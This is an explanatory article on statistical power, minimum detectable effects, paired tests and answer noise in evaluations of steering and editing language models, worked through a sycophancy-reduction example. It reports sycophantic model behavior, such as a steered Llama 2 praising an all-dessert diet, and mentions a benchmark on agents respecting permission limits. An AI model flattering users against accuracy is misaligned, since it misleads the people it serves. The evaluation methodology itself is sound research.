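# Statistical power and test-item selection in evaluations of steering and editing of language models

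## Steering, editing and what a test of them must detect

Steering and model editing change how a trained language model behaves without retraining it from scratch. To find out whether such an intervention worked, and whether it broke anything else, researchers run the changed model on a set of prompts and score the answers. Too few prompts can easily lead to the wrong conclusion, and the number needed depends on the size of the change the researchers hope to see.

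### Two kinds of intervention

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds the text so far as long lists of numbers, its activations. Steering alters those numbers while the model answers. In the simplest form the researcher picks one layer and adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how strongly the vector is applied, and its sign sets the direction. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built steering vectors from pairs of prompts that contain the same question but end in opposite answers, one showing a behavior and the other its opposite. Each vector is the average difference in activations across the pairs. One of their vectors was for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user even when that makes its answers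 less accurate. When a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 with the vector added called it a great idea. With the vector subtracted, it advised against the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat.

Model editing changes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen fact. The change persists in every later conversation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. Before the edit, GPT completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The method makes GPT associate the Space Needle with Paris instead by computing a small update to a single weight matrix in a middle layer.

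Steering and editing each need two kinds of measurement. A control outcome measures how far the intervention produces the behavior it targets, such as how often the steered model is sycophantic or how often the edited model says "Paris". A capability outcome measures how well the model still does everything the intervention should not have changed. Editing papers usually report both under other names. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) uses three common measures. Success (the new answer appears for the original prompt) and generality (it also appears for paraphrases) are control outcomes, and locality (answers to unrelated prompts stay the same) is a capability outcome. *SCAN* (2026) adds a broader capability outcome, accuracy on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

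Steering may lower a model's general accuracy along with the behavior it targets. When Panickssery and colleagues subtracted the sycophancy vector from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.56 over 50 questions. Subtracting it at a neighboring layer also lowered the average probability of the correct answer on 570 MMLU questions from 0.63 to 0.58. They concluded that steering does not significantly affect MMLU performance. That may be right, but a five-point drop is not obviously negligible beside a seven-point reduction in sycophancy. Settling the question would require calculating how small a change 50 or 570 questions can detect.

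### A worked example

Suppose two steering methods, A and B, are meant to reduce sycophancy. Method A leaves 45% of the model's answers sycophantic, and method B leaves 40%. What design would detect this 5-point gap? All the calculations that follow use these invented numbers.

They are plausible. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked two small models trivia questions, objected to the answers with scripted lines such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often a model swapped a correct answer for a wrong one. Without steering, the models did so in 41.8% and 43.1% of episodes. An item in the worked example can have the same form, scored 1 if the model switches to a wrong answer and 0 if it doesn't.

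The real gap between two methods may be smaller than 5 points. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built sycophancy vector with vectors for general personas on Gemma 2 27B. The purpose-built vector lowered the sycophancy rate by 8.9 points, and the "Skeptic" persona vector lowered it by 9.6. The 0.7-point difference is about two answers in each test half of 300 prompts. A 5-point gap would be more than half of either vector's effect.

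### Errors, power and the minimum detectable effect

The 45% and 40% are the rates over all the prompts that a researcher might have used. Any actual test includes only some of them, so the measured gap will miss the true one by some amount. The standard error is the typical size of that miss: the standard deviation of the measured value over many imagined repetitions of the same test. For a single rate $p$ on $n$ independent yes/no items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the textbook formula

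$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

With 200 prompts and a rate of 45%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. If method B gets its own 200 prompts, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, about 4.9 points, which is as large as the gap. Giving both methods the same prompts usually reduces this error. Real tests can be just as imprecise. Aamir and Bin Adil put one model's rate on held-out questions at 44.6%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly two standard errors either side) of 35.9% to 53.3%. They used 276 episodes built on 69 questions.

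In a conventional significance test, a difference between two methods counts as significant if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. A false positive is a significant result when the methods are in fact equally sycophantic, and the 1.96 threshold keeps the chance of this at 5%. A false negative is a nonsignificant result when the methods do differ. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when the true difference is of a stated size.

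A test's power depends on the size of the effect. A test with 90% power for a 10-point gap has only about 37% power for a 5-point gap, so it makes no sense to call a test "well powered" without stating the effect size. The usual approach is to fix the power at 80% and calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the design detects with that power.

The arithmetic is short. Measured gaps scatter around the true gap in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. For 80% of the measured gaps to clear the threshold at 1.96 standard errors, the true gap must therefore sit at $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors:

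$$MDE = 2.8 \times SE$$

Two separate sets of 200 prompts give a minimum detectable effect of about 14 points. In the worked example, the standard error of the gap must be no more than $5/2.8$, or about 1.8 points.

Null results are much easier to interpret when a paper states the smallest effect its design could detect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behavior shifts each of 67 behaviors, as scored by an automated judge on a scale from 1 to 4. It reports that its design could detect shifts of 0.10 to 0.12, and that the median significant shift was 0.20 to 0.25. Where it found no significant shift, a shift of 0.5 is therefore unlikely, but one of 0.05 remains quite possible.

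The effect size used in a power calculation should come from outside the test. Power computed afterwards from the observed gap gives no information beyond the p-value, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) point out in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*.

### The items and the population behind them

All of this treats the prompts as a sample. Miller explicitly assumes that the questions in a test come at random from a "super-population", a hypothetical and infinite pool of questions that might have been in it. This assumption is normally right for sycophancy, because the claim that B beats A is meant to hold for prompts beyond the 200 trivia questions in the test. A second researcher who wrote 200 new questions would get a somewhat different gap, and the standard error should account for that variation.

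Sometimes, though, an evaluation is only about the fixed set of items it tests. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, lists cases such as reporting a score on a published benchmark or auditing an item bank. Editing can be another such case. If a company needs to correct 500 specific facts in its model, it wants to know how many of those 500 edits worked, and there is no wider pool of facts to generalize to. A repeat of the test would use the same 500 items, so differences between items add no uncertainty to the score. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the model would answer the same items differently next time. If the model always picks its most probable next word, as it did in Aamir and Bin Adil's tests, its answers don't vary and the score is an exact count.

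Ye gives an extreme case in which a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Its score is 50% on every run, yet the sampling formula still produces a nonzero standard error. That standard error is too large if the score is meant to describe only this fixed set of problems, but correct if it is meant to estimate performance on new ones.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, call the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both results can be correct, but it is a mistake to compute the narrow interval for the fixed set and then word the conclusion as if it held for prompts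 in general.

The super-population is also something of a fiction, since no researcher draws prompts from a list of all possible prompts. The standard error applies only to more items of the same kind, made in the same way. With two thousand trivia questions and one scripted objection, researchers would learn very precisely how the model responds to that objection on trivia questions, but not how it responds to a user's politics or poem.

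### What low power costs

A test with low power often misses real effects. Two separate sets of 200 prompts give a standard error of roughly 5 points, and with that error a true gap of 5 points between methods reaches significance only 17% of the time. About five in six teams running the test would find no significant difference, and they might well report that the methods perform equally well.

What happens to the sixth team is less obvious and arguably worse. With that standard error, a gap has to measure at least 9.8 points before it counts as significant. The true gap is 5. So the sixth team can only succeed if chance has roughly doubled the effect, and the number it publishes will be wrong. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. They also track how often a significant result points in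 the wrong direction. The same calculation for the worked example, assuming a bell curve, gives these values:

| Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap that is significant | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Significant gaps that favor the wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 points | 3.5 points | 80% | 5.6 points | almost none |
| 2.5 points | 4.9 points | 52% | 6.9 points | almost none |
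| 5 points | 9.8 points | 17% | 12.5 points | 1% |
| 10 points | 19.6 points | 8% | 24 points | 9% |

The last row is realistic. It would result from using two separate sets of 50 prompts, and Panickssery and colleagues tested each behavior on 50 held-out questions. They used the same 50 with and without steering, though, which makes an effect easier to detect.

Other calculations also show that significant results from low-powered tests overstate the true effect. Card and colleagues considered a test set of 500 items on which two models agree 90% of the time and truly differ by 2 points. Power was about 0.25, and significant results overstated the difference by a factor of 1.9. In the simulated experiments in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, the factor was about 1.4 at a power of 0.46 and 1.8 at 0.22. The inflation can be larger in real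 data. In *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry*, a study of brain recordings, samples of 30 had an average power of about 0.10, and 98.6% of the significant features had effects more than five times those in the full dataset. That study measured effects as a share of variance, which is a squared quantity, so the equivalent inflation of a simple difference would be smaller, but more than double.

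Exaggerated effects also distort the planning of later studies. Suppose a team reads that method B has a 12.5-point advantage and plans a replication with 80% power to detect it, which requires a standard error of about 4.5 points. If the true gap is 5 points, the replication has only 20% power. It will probably fail, and the failure will look like evidence against a method that really is better. This is why Gelman and Carlin warn against taking the planned effect size from a small earlier study.

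### What the designer can choose

The standard error is the part of the power calculation that the researcher can control, since the true gap is fixed and the 5% error rate and 80% power are conventions. It depends on the number of test items, the number of answers per item and the number of behaviors tested. More items reduce item noise, the uncertainty that arises because the test contains only some of the possible prompts. More answers per item reduce answer noise, which arises because a model can respond differently to the same prompt on another try. Extra answers are often easier to get than good new prompts, but they don't reduce item noise. A claim that B steers better than A in general, and not just on sycophancy, requires testing other behaviors too, however many sycophancy prompts the test includes.

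## How many test items one comparison needs

In the worked example, the standard error of the gap must be about 1.8 points or less. The number of prompts this takes depends heavily on whether methods A and B answer the same prompts.

### The paired formula

Run both methods on the same $n$ prompts, and on each prompt subtract B's score from A's. Call this difference $D$. The average of $D$ is the measured gap, and its standard error is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(D)/n}$. A design has 80% power when the true gap is 2.8 standard errors wide, which gives the minimum detectable effect:

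$$MDE = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(D)/n}$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of items needed to detect a chosen gap:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\text{gap}^2}$$

The formula works for any kind of score. With yes/no scores, $D$ is 1 if only A's answer is sycophantic, −1 if only B's is, and 0 if the two methods agree. Its variance then depends on the two rates and on the correlation $\rho$ between the methods' scores across prompts:

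$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

The first two terms are the separate variances of the two methods, and the last is the reduction in variance from pairing. On some trivia questions the model gives in to the user under either method, and on others it never does. If a test happens to include many questions of one kind, both rates shift in the same direction, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of the shift.

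For rates of 45% and 40% and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is $0.2475 + 0.24 - 0.146 = 0.341$. The test therefore needs $7.84 \times 0.341 / 0.05^2$, or about 1,070 prompts. If each method had its own prompts, the last term would vanish and each method would need about 1,530 prompts, for a total of about 3,060.

| Items | Minimum detectable effect, same items for both methods | Minimum detectable effect, separate items for each method | Power for a 5-point gap, same items |
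|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 points | 28 points | 9% |
| 100 | 16 points | 20 points | 14% |
| 500 | 7 points | 9 points | 48% |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 6 points | 77% |

The table uses a variance of 0.341 in every row. This slightly overstates the gap in the top row, because a gap of 23 points would put method B's rate near 20%, where yes/no scores vary less. The corrected gap is about 22 points, so pairing does little to improve a 50-prompt test.

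Small gaps take far more prompts to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 270 prompts, and detecting a 2.5-point gap takes about 4,300. The 0.7-point difference that Kelkar and colleagues measured between two steering vectors would take roughly 55,000 prompts at the same variance. Writing that many is impractical, and a ranking based on such a difference mostly reflects noise.

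### McNemar's test

If the true rates and correlation are as assumed, 1,070 prompts should divide on average like this:

| | B sycophantic | B not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| A sycophantic | 271 | 211 |
| A not sycophantic | 157 | 431 |

McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes/no data, uses only the 211 and the 157. These are the discordant items, on which exactly one method's answer was sycophantic. If the methods were equally sycophantic, each discordant item would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin flip. With $b$ items on one side and $c$ on the other, the test statistic is

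$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Here the test statistic is $54/\sqrt{368}$, or 2.8 standard errors, which is what the design was meant to provide. An exact version of the test computes the coin-flip probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve.

The 702 prompts on which the methods agree carry no information about which is better. They still count toward the size of the gap, which is $(b-c)/n$. Since $D^2$ is 1 on a discordant item and 0 on any other, the variance has a second form:

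$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = p_{disc} - \text{gap}^2$$

where $p_{disc}$ is the share of discordant items, here 34.4%. This form is often easier to plan with, because most people can guess how often two methods will disagree more readily than they can guess a correlation.

The share of items on which two methods disagree can matter more than the size of the gap between their scores. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways of helping models answer questions about long videos. Adding evidence to the prompt produced disagreements on only 2.5% to 7.5% of items, while changing which video frames the model saw produced more. As a result, a 3.0-point gain from added evidence was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection on the same number of questions.

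### Choosing the correlation

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and overestimating the correlation leaves a comparison underpowered. A team that expects 0.4 will write about 920 prompts. If the true value is 0.2, the team needs about 1,220, and its power with 920 is 68%. A pilot on about a hundred prompts gives a rough estimate of the correlation, so it is safer to plan for a value near the low end of the range consistent with the pilot.

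Real correlations between models' scores vary widely. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports them for models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder, 12,032-question successor to MMLU. Scores for the first- and second-ranked models, two versions from one family, correlated at 0.92, and detecting their 1.18-point gap takes about 1,700 questions. The fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart but correlated at only 0.45, so detecting that larger gap takes about 5,800.

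Two steered copies of one model are also closely related, so the correlation between their scores may well be higher than 0.3. But steering is meant to change answers, and two strong vectors that change different answers could lower the correlation a lot. With rates of 45% and 40%, the correlation between yes/no scores can't exceed 0.90.

### Miller's formula is a paired formula

Miller gives a more general sample-size formula:

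$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \, \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap, and the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. The $\sigma^2$ terms measure answer noise and shrink as $K$, the number of answers per question, grows. $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' expected scores. Miller calculates it by adding the variances of the two expected scores and subtracting twice their covariance.

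With one answer per question, the numerator of the fraction equals $\mathrm{Var}(D)$, and the formula is the same as the one derived above.

Kotawala repeatedly and mistakenly describes this formula as unpaired. Miller's equation 9 includes the covariance term, and Miller introduces it as a paired analysis. Miller also gives an unpaired standard error for models tested on different questions, but doesn't use it to plan sample sizes. Kotawala found that, across 40 comparisons, a paired design needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than a calculation that ignores the covariance. This finding still holds, but it measures the benefit of pairing, not an improvement on Miller's formula.

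Miller's own numerical example contains an error. It assumes that two models' scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, sets $\omega^2$ to 1/9, and finds that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so $\omega^2$ should be 1/12 and the answer about 730. (The published figure would be right for a correlation of one third.) Miller concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. For yes/no answers, that minimum is if anything too low, since detecting a 3-point gap at the worked example's variance takes about 3,000.

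### Kotawala's leaderboard reanalysis

Kotawala applied the paired formula to public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the analysis calculates how many questions a test would need to detect a true gap the size of the observed one with 80% power. If the benchmark has fewer questions, the pair is "unresolved".

The first dataset compared five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, giving 40 pairwise comparisons. Eleven were unresolved: all seven with gaps of 2 points or less, and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 comparisons with larger gaps were resolved. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine pairs of neighboring models were unresolved, even with 12,032 questions. Correcting for multiple tests raised the first count to 14 of 40, and accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the second to six of nine.

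These counts can overstate how many rankings are noise, because "resolved" is a stricter standard than "statistically significant". A pair counts as resolved only if its gap is at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. The gap between the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro had a p-value of 0.007, so that pair counted as unresolved. An ordinary test at the 5% level would separate the two models, leaving three of the nine neighboring pairs indistinguishable instead of four.

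A separate check gives better evidence that the formula works. For each of three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points, Kotawala drew random sets of questions of the size the formula gives and ran McNemar's test on each set. Across 1,000 draws per pair, the test reached significance 80% to 83% of the time. That rate fell to around 70% with 20% fewer questions and rose to nearly 90% with 20% more.

### Calculators and software

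Many power calculators handle only two separate groups. If the calculator gives the number of items per method, a researcher with a paired design can multiply that number by $1 - \rho$ to get the number of items needed. In the worked example, 1,530 × 0.7 is about 1,070.

Kotawala shows that the shortcut can give only about half the test items needed. For rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the correct number is 1,028. A researcher who starts with a calculator result of 736 gets 736 × 0.7, or 515. The 736 is too low because it allows for sampling error in only one of the two rates, while the gap between two measured rates contains error from both.

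Kotawala attributes the 736 to Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook formula, the program G*Power and the R package pwr. That attribution is doubtful, because two separate groups at these rates need about 1,470 items each, and the two-sample function in pwr uses the formula that gives this larger figure. Kotawala treats the problem as a user error and leaves open whether published evaluations contain it. Readers can check a calculator by entering 65% and 60% with no correlation. The shortcut is suitable only if the result is close to 1,470.

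The Python library evalci (Chandrahas, 2026) has the opposite problem. Its power function uses the formula for separate groups by default, so in the worked example it would give about 1,530 prompts, nearly 50% more than a paired test needs. It also has a simulation mode that accepts a correlation, but Chandrahas describes that setting as simplified and its results as only indicative. For the analysis itself, evalci runs paired tests, including McNemar's, and switches to the exact version when there are fewer than 25 discordant items.

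Simulation is the most general method, and Card and colleagues recommend it because many language tasks don't fit a standard formula. For the worked example, a researcher would simulate 1,070 prompts, giving each one of the four outcomes in the McNemar table with probabilities of 25.3%, 19.7%, 14.7% and 40.3%. The researcher would then run the planned test and repeat both steps a few thousand times. The power is the share of tests that give a significant result. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) presents sk-power, an open-source Python library that runs such simulations and estimates minimum detectable effects.

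### Small tests and rates near 0% or 100%

All these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. This approximation can fail when there are few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions, using true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

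Calling this kind of shortfall "fairly catastrophic" seems too strong for the 100-question case. Most of the shortfall occurs at rates near 0% or 100%, and the usual interval is decent for a rate of 45% on 100 prompts. The larger problem is that such a test can't detect a gap under 16 percentage points.

The usual interval is useless, though, when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, and interventions often produce such rates. Editing methods may succeed on almost every fact, and strong steering can nearly eliminate a behavior. Suppose that a steered model gives no sycophantic answers on 50 prompts. The standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ is then zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 50 prompts can't prove that the model is never sycophantic. With two sycophantic answers, the interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, even though a rate can't be negative. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty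 by resampling the observed data, doesn't help when there are no sycophantic answers, because resampling 50 zeros only produces zeros.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single rate. One is the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate $\hat p$, with the standard error calculated from the candidate true rate instead of the measured one. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

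$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval is 0% to 7.1% for zero sycophantic answers out of 50, and 1.1% to 13.5% for two out of 50. An alternative is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After $S$ sycophantic answers out of $n$, the updated distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(1 + S,\, 1 + n - S)$, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Its upper end is 7.0% for zero out of 50. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an older exact method, is also valid but usually wider than necessary.

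Comparing two models on the same questions is harder. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, every non-Bayesian interval for the paired difference missed the true value too often when the test was small. They recommend a Bayesian calculation that draws thousands of candidate values for the two rates and their correlation, then weights each candidate by how well it fits the observed pairs of scores. A simpler alternative is to draw from a separate Beta distribution for each model and subtract, but this ignores the pairing, so the interval is usually wider than necessary.

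Nobody has a firm cutoff for "small". Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid giving one, although their full title mentions "a few hundred" data points. Kotawala tried five paired tests on simulated data with 500 items, and all had false positive rates within about one percentage point of the intended 5%. The exact McNemar test was a little conservative at that size, with a median power of 76% compared with the 80% predicted by the formula.

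In a paired test, the number of discordant items matters more than the total. With only five discordant items, no result can be significant, because even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.06. A 50-prompt version of the worked example would have about 17, and at least 13 would have to favor the same method, which means a measured gap of 18 points or more. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, gives similar figures. To reach 80% power with nine discordant pairs, the true split has to be about 91 to 9, while a 3-to-1 split takes about 30 discordant pairs. After this calculation, the protocol increased the number of pairs in its refusal test from 30 to 50, but it still describes the test as able to detect only strong asymmetries.

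If the number of test items stays fixed, however, more disagreement makes small effects harder to detect. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, has 45 scenarios in each comparison. Its minimum detectable effect rises from 18.5 points when 10 scenarios are discordant to 42.4 points when all 45 are.

The same calculation applies when both methods score near 100%. Suppose one editing method succeeds on 98% of facts and another on 96%, again with a correlation of 0.3. The variance of $D$ is 0.042, about an eighth of its value in the sycophancy example. But the gap is only two percentage points, so detecting it takes about 810 facts, of which about 34 will be discordant.

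### Power computed after the test

Observed power is the power calculated from the observed gap and its standard error. Calculating it after a nonsignificant result, to check whether the test had enough power, adds nothing to the p-value. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) explains that both depend only on how many standard errors the observed gap is from zero, so each can be calculated from the other. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 always means an observed power of about 50%, and a p-value of 0.50 always means about 10%.

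Using observed power to interpret a null result can even make evidence of a difference look like evidence of equality. Suppose two tests both measure a 3-point gap, neither significant, and the second has the smaller standard error. The second test has higher observed power, so its null result would count as stronger evidence that the methods are equal. But it also has the lower p-value, so it is actually stronger evidence that they differ.

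Kotawala's measure also uses the observed gap, and the paper acknowledges that for a single pair the measure contains no information beyond the p-value. It can help in choosing the size of the next benchmark, though a gap chosen in advance is a better basis for that choice.

Hoenig and Heisey also object to treating the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true effect after a nonsignificant test. In the worked example with 1,000 prompts, the minimum detectable effect is 5.2 points. If the measured gap is 3.5 points, the result isn't significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 7.1 points. A true gap of 7 points is therefore still compatible with the data, even though the design had 97% power to detect one.

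The minimum detectable effect helps researchers plan a test and judge whether its design was sensible. After the data are collected, the confidence interval shows which gaps remain plausible. If the measured gap had been zero, the interval would have run from −3.6 to 3.6 points, and the researcher could have ruled out a 5-point advantage for either method.

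## Repeated answers, automated judges and measurement noise

The figure of 1,070 prompts applies when each method answers each prompt once. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces the answer noise, so the test needs fewer prompts but more answers.

### Item variance and answer variance

On prompt $i$, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the probabilities of a sycophantic answer under methods A and B. The variance of the paired difference $D$ then has two parts:

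$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(a_i - b_i)}_{\text{item variance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[a_i(1-a_i) + b_i(1-b_i)]}_{\text{answer variance}}$$

The item variance, $\omega^2$ in Miller's formula, reflects how much the true gap differs from prompt to prompt. The answer variance is the sum of the two $\sigma^2$ terms. With $K$ answers per prompt from each method, only the answer variance shrinks:

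$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{\text{item variance} + \text{answer variance}/K}{\text{gap}^2}$$

Suppose the variance of 0.341 in the worked example is the sum of an item variance of 0.100 and an answer variance of 0.241. The item variance would be about this large if A were 50 percentage points more likely than B to give a sycophantic answer on 25% of prompts, 50 points less likely on 15%, and equally likely on the rest.

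| Answers per prompt | Prompts needed | Answers needed from each method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,070 | 1,070 |
| 2 | 693 | 1,386 |
| 5 | 466 | 2,330 |
| 20 | 353 | 7,060 |
| Unlimited | 315 | Unlimited |

Collecting five answers per prompt instead of one reduces the number of prompts needed by more than half but more than doubles the total number of answers. Going from five to twenty reduces the number of prompts by only another 113 and triples the total number of answers.

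Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so the 2,330 answers in the third row are not independent items. The right analysis averages the scores for each prompt and computes the standard error across the 466 averages. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 coding problems. Pooling all the runs gave confidence intervals that were about half the correct width for conclusions about new problems and about twice the correct width for conclusions about those 99 problems alone.

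### When to repeat and when to add items

If new prompts are free, one answer per prompt is always the most efficient choice. Repetition pays off when prompts are expensive. Zhou and colleagues give the number of answers that minimizes the total cost:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{answer variance}}{\text{item variance}} \times \frac{\text{cost of an item}}{\text{cost of an answer}}}$$

In a paired comparison, the "cost of an answer" is the cost of one scored answer from each method. With the worked example's variances, collecting a second pair of answers per prompt is worthwhile once a new prompt costs more than about 0.8 times as much as a pair, and five pairs are optimal when a prompt costs about ten times as much. A team that draws from a public set of thousands of trivia questions should therefore ask each question once, while a team that writes and checks every prompt by hand should probably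 collect five or more answers per prompt from each method.

Repetition improved the precision of the coding scores much less. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, compared with 46% for the gap in the worked example. On average, the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so there was little answer noise to remove. Zhou and colleagues also used a low sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes the choice of words less random. The scores were also for single models, so they didn't benefit from pairing.

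The share of score variance that comes from answer noise also depends on the task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found that differences between questions made up 30% to 77% of the variance on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and answer noise made up the rest.

### Wang's measurements

The best evidence on paired comparisons comes from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which covers more than 100,000 pairs of models and millions of scored answers. For each pair, Wang estimated the item noise and the answer noise in the difference between the two models' scores. Answer noise was usually larger than item noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the item variance was typically less than a quarter of the answer variance. Repeating answers would help more there than in the worked example,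 where the ratio is about 0.4.

The total noise was surprisingly predictable. For many benchmarks, Wang found that

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) \approx p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of one of the models. A simple model explains the rule. Suppose that both models have the same chance $u$ of solving a given problem, and that $u$ varies across problems according to a $\mathrm{Beta}(p, 1-p)$ distribution, in which most problems are either nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Each model's answer variance then averages $p(1-p)/2$, the two add up to $p(1-p)$, and there is no item variance.

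The rule is equivalent to assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the models' single answers. In the worked example, it would give a variance of about 0.245 and require about 770 prompts. The assumed answer variance of 0.241 is almost exactly what Wang's model predicts. The test needs the other 300 prompts because A and B work on different prompts.

Wang illustrates the gains with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, for two models with accuracies near 50%:

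| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate problems, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate problems, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same problems, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same problems, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

For 80% power, the true gap has to be about 1.4 times the figure in the last column. Even so, pairing and averaging together make gaps of roughly 3 to 6 points detectable with 164 problems.

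### Does this apply to steered models?

Wang's closest case compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 software engineering tasks. The standard error from variation between items was only about a sixth of that from variation between repeated answers. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the measured difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. A model and its steered version are also closely related, which gives some reason to expect a similar pattern.

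But all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, not of a behavior that steering targets. The item variance would be zero if a vector lowered the chance of a sycophantic answer by 5 points on every prompt, and large if it changed that chance greatly on some prompts and not at all on others. Steering could also make a model's answers more or less consistent, which would directly change the answer noise. So Wang's finding seems likely to hold for capability tests of mildly steered models, but whether it holds for control outcomes is an open question.

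A pilot can settle this for a particular test. It needs at least two answers per prompt from each method, because the two kinds of variance can't be separated with one. The item variance is then

$$\text{item variance} = \mathrm{Var}(\bar D_i) - \text{answer variance}/K$$

where $\bar D_i$ is the average difference on prompt $i$. The subtraction matters. With five answers per prompt, the averages in the worked example would have a variance of 0.148, almost 50% more than the true item variance. When Wang left out the correction on MATH500, with five answers per problem, the estimates were off by about 70%, and adding more problems did not help.

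### Token probabilities and temperature zero

Some tests can eliminate answer noise entirely. If the prompt is a multiple-choice question and the model must reply with a single letter, the researcher can use the probability the model assigns to each letter as the score. Miller recommends this wherever possible. It gives the same precision as unlimited repetition, so the worked example would need only about 315 prompts, each run once per method. Panickssery and colleagues use this kind of score when they report the average probability of the sycophantic answer.

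The method doesn't work when the model reasons before it answers, because the final probabilities then depend on the particular reasoning it produced. Multiple-choice scores also may not reflect how the model behaves in free text.

Setting the temperature to zero should make repeated answers identical, because the model then always picks its most probable next word. But this in effect rounds the probability of each answer to 0% or 100%. Suppose the chance of a sycophantic one-word answer to a prompt is 55% under A and 45% under B. At temperature zero, A is always sycophantic on that prompt and B never is, so a 10-point difference is measured as 100 points. If the chances are 90% and 60%, both are always sycophantic and the 30-point difference disappears.

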